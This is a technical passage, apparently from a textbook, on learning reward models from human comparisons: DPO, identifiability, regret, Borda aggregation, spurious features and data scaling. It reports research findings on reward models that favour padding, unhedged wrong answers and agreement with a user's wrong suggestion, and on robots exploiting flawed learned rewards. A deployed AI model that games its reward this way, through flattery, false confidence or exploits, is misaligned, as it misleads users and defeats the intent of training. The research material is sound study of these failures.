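Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1, solving the formula for the reward gives

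$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's. What remains of the score contains only the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\rho$, and DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss $L$ of that score:

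$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=L(r_\pi),\qquad r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

A response's score is now $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. With $\beta=0.1$, if A scores 1 point higher than B, training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 22,000.

In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions. DPO is also much simpler to run, since the policy doesn't have to generate new text during training. But it still assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it has all the weaknesses of that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* favours a separate reward model when judgements are scarce or the assumed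 model of the judge is doubtful.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Many scoring functions can fit the same set of comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines which of them would still fit if the data were unlimited, and when the choice among those matters. The ambiguity is harmless if every remaining function leads to the same result in the intended use.

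The simplest ambiguity is that adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. For example, scores of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as scores of 1 and 0. The best policy also stays the same, because the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor.

A subtler one appears when a response earns reward in steps, such as sentences or tool calls. Let $s$ be the text so far and $s'$ the text after the next step, and give every partial text an arbitrary value $\Phi$, with 0 for a finished response. *Potential-based shaping* changes the reward for each step to

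$$r'(s,s')=r(s,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Each intermediate value of $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by $-\Phi$ of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Suppose a three-step response earns 0, 0 and 1. If $\Phi$ is 0 for the prompt, 0.5 after the first step and 0.8 after the second, the rewards become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total is still 1, so judges' comparisons of complete responses cannot be used to distinguish the two versions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat such rewards as equivalent in *From r to Q*, which extends DPO to individual tokens. Judges who could also compare fragments of any length would remove this ambiguity.

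Comparing clips of equal length, as in the early robot experiments, also leaves part of the reward undetermined. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, pointed out that adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher total. But it can reverse the goal: an agent that loses a point for every step hurries to the exit, and adding two points per step would make it stay away from the exit.

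Judges who sometimes pick the worse response reveal more than judges who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one response is than the other. A perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning something or losing 10. The gamble is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a consistent judge who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

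The scale of the scores also matters for language models, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

| What comparisons may leave open | Training on the same task | Reusing the score elsewhere |
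|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Harmless | Misleads anyone who compares scores across prompts, for instance to send low-scoring answers to a human reviewer |
| Potential-based shaping | Harmless to the best policy | Misleads anyone who reads the step scores as showing which step earned the reward |
| A constant for each step | Harmless if every run has the same length | Can reverse the goal if runs can end early |
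| The scale | Changes how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy back | Gives one score arbitrary weight when developers add it to another |
| Scores for responses nobody compared | Harmless only if the policy never produces them | Dangerous if a new setting makes them common |

The last row matters most because real judges see only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. Skalse and colleagues instead analyse data that covers everything that can happen, so the only scores left completely undetermined are those of events that cannot occur. Collecting more comparisons reduces the error on responses like those that people judged, but the scores of other responses depend on how the network happens to generalise.

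A new setting can also allow behavior that was impossible when the comparisons were collected. If a coding agent had no access to email while people judged its work, their comparisons provide no information about which emails it should send. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result about data that depends only on how much future reward each action brings on average, such as demonstrations by certain kinds of expert. A reward learned from such data can take any value in the new environment wherever actions have different consequences than they did in the original one. Comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise constrain the reward more tightly than such data does, so the theorem does not rule out transferring a reward learned from them.

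### What the judge may really be comparing

The usual version of the Bradley–Terry model for clips of behaviour adds up the reward in each clip and compares the totals. Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips this way. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other clip, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with only a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

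They propose that people judge how good the decisions were. The measure is *regret*, the amount of future reward that the agent gave up by not acting optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that an agent could still collect from situation $s$. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(\text{reward in the clip}+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

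For example, an agent might lose a point per step and start five steps from the goal. In one two-step clip it walks towards the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another it walks away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. The regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the first clip.

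Fitting the usual model to judges who think in terms of regret can produce the wrong behaviour. To explain the 98%, the model has to score a step towards the goal 2 points higher than a step away. Adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the model's predictions for clips of equal length, so scores of 0 and −2 fit perfectly, and so do 2 and 0. With the first pair of scores, the best policy walks straight to the goal. With the second, an agent that steps back and forth collects 2 points on every round trip, so it never finishes. The true reward of −1 for every step fits the data worse than either pair.

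Knox and colleagues tested the two models against people's preferences. They taught participants a delivery game on a grid, in which each event was worth a stated amount of money, and collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 who understood it. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the usual one, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models gave people's actual choices typical probabilities of 57% and 54%, so the regret model described the choices better, but neither model described them well. When there were few preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. With hundreds of preferences, rewards learned with either model led to near-optimal behaviour.

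The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is doubtful for hard tasks. The choice between the two models matters little for ordinary chatbot training, where a whole response counts as one action and the models largely coincide. It matters more for agents that work in many steps, if people judge excerpts of their work.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the opposite approach and changed the judges to suit the model. They used similar grid games and tried three methods:

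- **Showing the number.** Some participants saw each clip's total reward and others saw its regret. Nobody told them to use the figure, but their choices moved towards it. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would need to know the true reward already.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised using it. Their choices fitted the intended model better in both groups. Rewards learned from the regret group also improved, but those from the total-reward group did comparatively poorly.
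- **Changing the question.** Rewording "Which path do you prefer?" helped in some settings and not others.

When participants trained on one game and then judged another, only those who had learned to add up rewards kept using that method. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar game. Training judges therefore looks useful when the method is simple, but least likely to work when people can't tell what the best decision would have been.

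### When judges want different things

The standard loss fits one score per response, even if the judges have different tastes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, income or mood, or the instructions the judge received. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

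Suppose 60% of judges rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. The average points are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = **1.2**
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = **1.4**
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = **0.4**

B wins, although 60% of judges prefer A to B. If the developers remove C, A wins by 60% to 40%. C is nobody's first choice, but including it changes which of the other two responses the policy learns to produce.

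The proof rests on a property of the loss. At its minimum (ignoring any small penalty on large scores), a response's predicted win rates against all the others must add up to its real win rates. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores follow the order of the real totals, which are the Borda counts. In this example, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C:

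| Pair | Real share preferring the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong majority preference between A and B because a single score per response cannot reproduce all three results. The unanimous win over C raises B's score.

One can defend B as the better choice because every judge ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. But developers who fit a reward model usually haven't chosen this rule, and the outcome depends on which responses they happened to sample.

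The rule also rewards dishonesty. If A's supporters all claim to prefer C to B, the counts become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A wins. Just over a third of them doing so would be enough to change the result. People do sometimes behave like this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants changed their answers when they believed they were training a system.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. With invented numbers, suppose that including the information loses 80% of users 1 point in wasted time and gains the other 20% 10 points. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but four in five comparisons go against including it, so the chatbot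 learns to leave it out. No method can always recover the order of the averages from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Borda count does get the order right if the disagreement is random noise that affects every response in the same way.

The effect shows up in real data. Anthropic published a set of comparisons in which labellers judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

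| Training data | How often the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy was to have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response, with a wide range indicating that judges would disagree. Ranking responses by the bottom of the range lowered the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Developers who know which question each labeller answered can train two reward models and decide openly how to weigh them. The range is more useful when nobody recorded which question each labeller answered, for instance because labellers read the same instructions differently.

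### Features that go along with quality

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when judges agree perfectly. Suppose that in every pair the better answer contains one more correct fact and is also 50 words longer. A reward of 1 point per correct fact predicts the same choices as a reward of 1 point per 50 words. But adding 150 words of padding to an answer leaves the first reward unchanged and raises the second by 3 points, enough to predict that 95% of judges will prefer the padded version. A feature that goes along with quality in the data without causing it is called *spurious*.

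Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons generated from that reward, then trained each robot on the learned reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
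|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45 and the successful policy 3.4, so the reinforcement learning had worked and the reward was at fault. In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned to give higher scores to smaller signed distances. This distance becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth and then keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

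When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles from the reaching task, success rose sharply. Developers of language models can't remove an answer's length or confidence in the same way, because the words that make it long or confident also convey its content.

Researchers can hold the content fixed and vary the style. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school mathematics problem, they took a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and had a language model expand the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often whether it was short or long. An older reward model favoured the long version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried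 to remove the preference for length, favoured short answers instead and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The next experiment put a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of some answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without a hedge higher, though a wrong answer does less harm if it admits doubt.

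Fein and colleagues also added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward models could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases.

Other surface features have similar effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reward models with rewrites of plain answers, including one that turns a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into a statement about "hemodynamic homeostasis". *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes reward models that give higher scores to answers that repeat the user's details, make their advice sound more urgent, or give precise ranges of uncertainty. Reward models may therefore reward doubt that sounds expert even if they penalise plain admissions of it.

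Some of these preferences are easy to reduce in a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the network's internal activity that separated long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before the network computed the score. This reduced the length bias, and a similar correction reduced the bias against hedging, while accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. The method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user. Any correction that made the reward models less likely to endorse a wrong suggestion also made them less likely to endorse a right one, or caused other problems.

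Removing one spurious feature can also push training towards another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small chatbot, its answers became shorter but more overconfident, and it got open-ended factual questions wrong more often. They proved that developers cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether a correction has removed a bias, replaced it with another or gone too far, even if they know the true reward of every response in the set. Developers have to examine the outputs of a policy trained on the corrected score.

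## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones

Even unlimited comparisons would leave parts of the reward undetermined, and developers have only a limited number. They pay for each judgement or find people's choices online, so they have to decide how many comparisons they need and which responses to ask about.

### What one comparison can teach

A comparison usually provides less than its maximum of one bit of information. If the reward model correctly gives one response a 98% chance of winning, the judge's choice provides 0.14 bits on average. When judges split evenly between two wordings of the same answer and the reward model already predicts an even split, the next choice is impossible to predict but still teaches the model nothing.

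A comparison teaches most when the reward models that fit the data so far make different predictions about it. Let $p$ be the first response's chance of winning according to one of these models, and let $h(p)$ be the unpredictability of such a choice in bits:

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With a bar for the average over all the plausible reward models, the information to expect from the comparison is

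$$I=h(\bar p)-\overline{h(p)}$$

Suppose two reward models are equally plausible, and one predicts a 90% chance that the judge will prefer the first response while the other predicts 10%. The average is 50%, so the judge's choice has 1 bit of uncertainty. Whichever model is right, 0.47 bits of that come from the judge's own inconsistency. The other 0.53 bits are the information the comparison is expected to provide about which model is right. If both models predict 50%, the comparison provides no information about which is right.

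A judge gives more information by ranking several responses than by comparing two. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a full ranking carries up to 4.6 bits. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs, which turns four responses into six comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that splitting works, but that fitting the whole ranking gives more accurate scores from the same data when there is enough of it.

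Public datasets range from thousands of comparisons to tens of millions. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into 15 million comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Where the judgements come from | Most information they can hold |
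|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | Trained annotators | 0.9 kilobytes |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | A language model | 13 kilobytes |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | A mixture of public datasets | 100 kilobytes |
| WorldPM | 15 million | StackExchange votes | 1.9 megabytes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Public datasets, checked by people and language models | 3.3 megabytes |

A reward model with eight billion parameters has to learn from ordinary text what an accurate or polite answer looks like before it is trained on comparisons. The model takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a few megabytes of human choices cannot teach it these qualities. The comparisons mainly teach it which of the qualities it can already detect should raise the score.

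### More comparisons or better ones

Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models keep improving as the number of comparisons grows. For each StackExchange question they took two answers with different vote totals and treated the one with more votes as the winner. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tested them on three kinds of comparison:

- **Adversarial pairs**, where one response contains a planted error or is well written but off the point. Every model kept improving with more data.
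- **Objective pairs**, such as a program that works and one that doesn't. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these tests and the smallest on none. The seven-billion model improved on some and got worse on others.
- **Subjective pairs**, where the right answer is whatever a person or GPT-4 preferred. More data did not help at any size.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the last result to style. As training went on, length had less effect on the reward models' scores, while many of the test judges liked long answers. Adjusting for style revealed an advantage for the 72-billion-parameter model over the seven-billion one, but more data still made no difference. The researchers suspect that StackExchange voters and the test judges also disagree in other ways. If so, another million votes would give a more precise estimate of the voters' preferences but no more information about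 those of chatbot users.

The number of comparisons needed therefore depended on the judge. In one test, the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt. On one chatbot benchmark, its picks scored highest after it had trained on 600,000 pairs. On another, whose judge was told to value concise answers, its picks kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

The training runs also show why some pairs are more useful than others. Very early in training, the reward model correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose slowly for the rest of training. A few comparisons are enough to teach the reward model a rule of thumb such as "longer is better", and after that it learns mostly from the exceptions.

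StackExchange votes can partly replace careful judgements. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on each of three smaller datasets, with and without training it on the votes first. On a test of identifying the correct program, adding the votes raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8% with HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, from 75.0% to 79.5% with UltraFeedback's 100,000, and only from 82.3% to 82.4% with RLHFlow's 800,000.

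Data that is easy to collect does not always help. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked public pairs to their training data, the reward model did no better than their starting model, which they had trained on a small, filtered set. With checked pairs, the reward model kept improving. An eight-billion-parameter model needed only about 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, to beat the best earlier open reward model on the average of six benchmarks. That earlier model had 70 billion parameters.

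The gain depended on how thoroughly people checked the pairs. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing it, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Score after training on their labels |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good answer to this request needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a way to run code | 74.2 |

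In a separate test, filtering the pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing those models similar examples that people had already labelled worked better. Scores rose again when Liu and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in the rejected pairs and trained on the result.

They also looked for pairs that the reward model was likely to get wrong. For each human-labelled pair that the model misjudged, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For each pair that it judged correctly, they retrieved fewer, down to one if it was confident. Some of the benefit of checking may therefore come from the choice of pairs.

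### Why a good fit can still produce a bad policy

A reward model can predict nearly all of judges' choices correctly and still lead training to a bad response, if the few choices it gets wrong are the ones that matter. Zhu and colleagues proved this with a small example. With names added to its two features, it looks like this:

| Response | Invented quotation | Worked example | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
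| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The developers collect thousands of comparisons between A and B, but only one between B and C. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the one judge who compares B and C has a 27% chance of preferring B. If that happens, the fitted reward model rewards invented quotations, because no other comparison provides evidence about them. The policy then learns to give A or B, both of which are at least a full point worse than D.

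Collecting more comparisons of A and B does not help, because they all contain the invented quotation. Testing the reward model on new comparisons collected the same way would not reveal the problem, since almost all of them would also be between A and B. Zhu and colleagues proved that the average loss from this procedure stays at or above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons the developers collect.

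What is missing is coverage, and one remedy is *pessimism*: give each response the lowest score that the data leave plausible. If $\hat r(y)$ is the fitted score of response $y$ and $u(y)$ its margin of error, the policy trains on

$$r_{\text{low}}(y)=\hat r(y)-u(y)$$

In the example, the margin of error for a feature is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons in which only one response had the feature. With 10,000 comparisons between A and B and one between B and C, the margin for an invented quotation is 100 times as wide as for a worked example. Relative to C, A and B therefore lose a lot of their score, and D loses almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues proved that the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of comparisons.

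This guarantee holds only if the data cover the features of the best response. If nobody had compared answers with and without a worked example, pessimism would have lowered D's score too. Pessimism helps a policy avoid responses that only seem good, but it doesn't help the policy find good responses of a kind that nobody has judged.

A large neural network has no exact margin of error, so developers use substitutes. Zhu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty is one, because it keeps the policy close to the text that people judged. But it is crude. If the starting model writes all four responses equally often, the penalty treats A and D alike, even though the data contain a lot of information about D's advantage over C and almost none about A's. The penalty also discourages responses that the starting model rarely writes, even when judges have compared many like them.

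### The square root of a logarithm

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, whatever method the developers use to fit the reward model. In their simplified setting, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A new prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$, which stands for how well judgements made for some prompts carry over to others. The developers pick $M$ pairs without knowing anything about the rewards or the prompt, and learn which response in each pair wins. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ nats then picks a relevant response. On average, its reward exceeds the starting policy's by at most

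$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two bounds on the gain, one from the KL budget and one from the data. For the first, the starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so the rewards of its responses follow the bell curve. By a standard inequality, a policy $K$ nats away can then gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive number $t$. This bound is tightest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

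$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ distinct responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others brings no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws from the bell curve. The best of $m$ draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

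Developers can come close to this ceiling. With $M$ comparisons, they can fully rank $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by comparing every pair, and the policy can then pick the best relevant one. Although $\sqrt{2M}$ is far smaller than $2M$, its logarithm is half as large, so the gain is smaller only by a factor of about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ and $K$ are large. Noisy judges do not change the form of the result.

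With $p=0.1$ and a KL budget large enough not to matter, the formula gives these ceilings:

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in standard deviations | KL budget needed to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.1 | 4.8 nats |
| 300,000 | 4.7 | 11.0 nats |
| 54 million | 5.7 | 16.2 nats |

Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by about half. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 adds only 0.15 standard deviations. The last column gives one way to set the KL budget for a given dataset size. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one doesn't raise the ceiling but makes the gold reward more likely to start falling.

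Aouad and colleagues then checked the shape of the curve with real language models. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a chatbot conversation dataset and paired them. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to compute the gold reward and pick the winner of each pair. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding new prompts each time. For each of 128 other prompts, they drew N responses, with N up to 8,192, and kept the one that the small model scored highest (best-of-N). They recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

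They fitted four curves to the results from ten versions of the smallest reward model, which had 0.6 billion parameters. An $R^2$ of 1 would be a perfect fit:

| Gain grows in proportion to | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out the last two curves. The first two look almost the same over this range, and for this reward model the difference between them was not statistically significant. When random noise flipped a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted very slightly better, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for larger reward models trained on noiseless labels. With either curve, each further improvement needs several times as much data as the one before.

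The good fit is reassuring because the theorem assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, and the real ones were not. But the experiment tests only the shape of the curve, not its height, because nobody measured $p$. It also used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of policy training, and a reward model instead of people.

### Collecting comparisons while the policy learns

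All the comparisons in that experiment used responses from one fixed model. Developers can instead collect on-policy comparisons, which use responses from the model being trained. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this requires fewer judgements. Each round of training moves the policy closer to the best one, so its responses cover the important differences better and the next round of comparisons is more informative.

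Their analysis measures poor coverage with a number $C$. If responses from the best policy vary 1,000 times as much in some important feature as those from the starting policy, $C$ is at least 1,000. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the developers will accept in the final policy. Leaving out constant factors, the number of comparisons needed is

$$\text{offline: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{on-policy: }C\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

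With $C=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, offline learning needs 100,000 comparisons and on-policy learning needs 2,300. The offline figure is a worst case that no method can avoid if all its comparisons come from the starting policy. The on-policy figure assumes batches large enough for the first one to make up for the starting policy's poor coverage. It also applies only while coverage is the main obstacle. Once the policy is very close to the best one, noise in the judges' choices becomes the main obstacle, and halving the error again takes about four times as many comparisons.

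Kim and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy fitted directly with DPO, and their experiments on language models also favoured on-policy data. Fresh comparisons matter less when the old ones already cover what the policy will write. That may be why fresh comparisons made little difference in the early experiments on story style, where a KL budget kept the policy near the starting model.

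Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how much data several forms of on-policy collection can save. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with one comparison for each prompt, and compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Responses that the judge compares | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two samples from the starting policy | The reward model learns from all the choices, and then the policy trains on its scores |
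| Periodic | Two samples from the latest policy | Both models train again from the beginning after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | A random two of sixteen samples from the current policy | Both models adjust after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The two of the sixteen whose comparison should teach most | Both models adjust after every 64 choices |

Each algorithm was judged by how often its trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's. All three alternatives did much better than the offline algorithm, and the information-directed one did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline algorithm's result from 200,000. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported reducing the number needed by a factor of two to five, on narrower sets of prompts.

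Part of the gain came from updating the reward model along with the policy. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline algorithm but clearly worse than their online one.

In earlier online methods, the policy improves for a while and then suddenly gets much worse. The usual training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. If the better response has a 70% chance, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2, so training pushes the worse response down as hard as it pushes the better one up. Asghari and colleagues also add a small positive number, called an *affirmative nudge*, to both signals. A nudge of 0.05 would make them +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the sudden decline and produced a better policy than lowering the learning rate or returning to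 an earlier version.

The last ingredient is a method for choosing which responses to compare. The reward model gets 100 small extra networks, each of which produces its own score. Each network includes a part with fixed random weights, so their scores for a response differ until the data bring them together. For each prompt, the algorithm picks, from all pairs among the sixteen samples, the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

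For example, one prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The algorithm rated the comparison of "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." as the least informative and that of "positive" with "Neutral" as the most informative. The extra networks increase the model's size by less than 5%.

In these experiments, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated every human choice and also decided the final win rates. Its choices are immediate, unaffected by fatigue, and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With human judges, collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean pausing training more than 300 times to wait for answers. The tenfold saving therefore shows how efficiently the algorithm learns the preferences of a large, consistent reward model, and human choices may give it less information.

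Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate a thousandfold saving. They fitted curves to their results and extended them to a million choices for the information-directed algorithm and a billion for the offline one.

### Why the ceiling and the saving are compatible

The theorem that gains grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the data does not rule out a tenfold saving, because it assumes that the developers choose the pairs without any knowledge of the rewards. The offline algorithm satisfies this assumption because it compares random samples from the starting policy, but the information-directed algorithm does not, because each choice affects which responses the policy generates next and which of them the judge sees.

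Adaptive choice alone would not help much in the theorem's setting, where every response has an independent reward. Earlier comparisons give no information about a response that nobody has compared, so picking a new one is no better than picking at random. Real responses share features, so comparing some of them gives information about others. If the first thousand comparisons train a policy to stop inventing quotations, the next thousand will be between better responses.

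Because the curve is so flat, large savings are also easier to achieve than they sound. With $p=0.1$, going from 20,000 blind comparisons to 200,000 raises the ceiling from 4.1 to 4.6 standard deviations. A method that improved the policy by half a standard deviation could therefore be credited with a tenfold saving in comparisons. This would save real money on judgements, but it would not make the responses ten times better. Aouad and colleagues leave the extension of their theorem to adaptive collection for future work.

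### Choosing the next pair

Different rules for choosing which pair of responses to ask about can each lead to a different choice. Suppose a developer can collect one more comparison and has these four candidate pairs. The gap is the first response's score minus the second's, with its margin of error.

| Pair | Estimated gap | First response's chance of winning | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
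| Two wordings of the same answer | 0 ± 0.1 | 48–52% | Closest to an even split |
| A good answer in an unfamiliar style and a poor one | 2 ± 1.5 | 62–97% | Widest margin of error |
| Two different answers | 0.5 ± 1 | 38–82% | Winner most in doubt, or most disagreement between reward models |
| The highest- and lowest-scoring samples | 5 ± 1 | 98–99.8% | Best against worst |

Picking the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50 is the simplest kind of *uncertainty sampling*. It works when the prediction is even because the reward model has not learned enough, but fails when the two responses are equally good. The prediction then stays at 50% no matter how many people compare them, so the method keeps selecting that pair.

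Picking the pair with the widest margin of error comes from *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing measurements. *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest margin of error across all pairs, and *D-optimal* design reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Both improve coverage. In the example with the invented quotations, a rule of this kind would immediately select more comparisons of B and C. Kim and colleagues used a version of G-optimal design to choose comparisons before training starts, and proved that their method then needs only two rounds and no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the best one.

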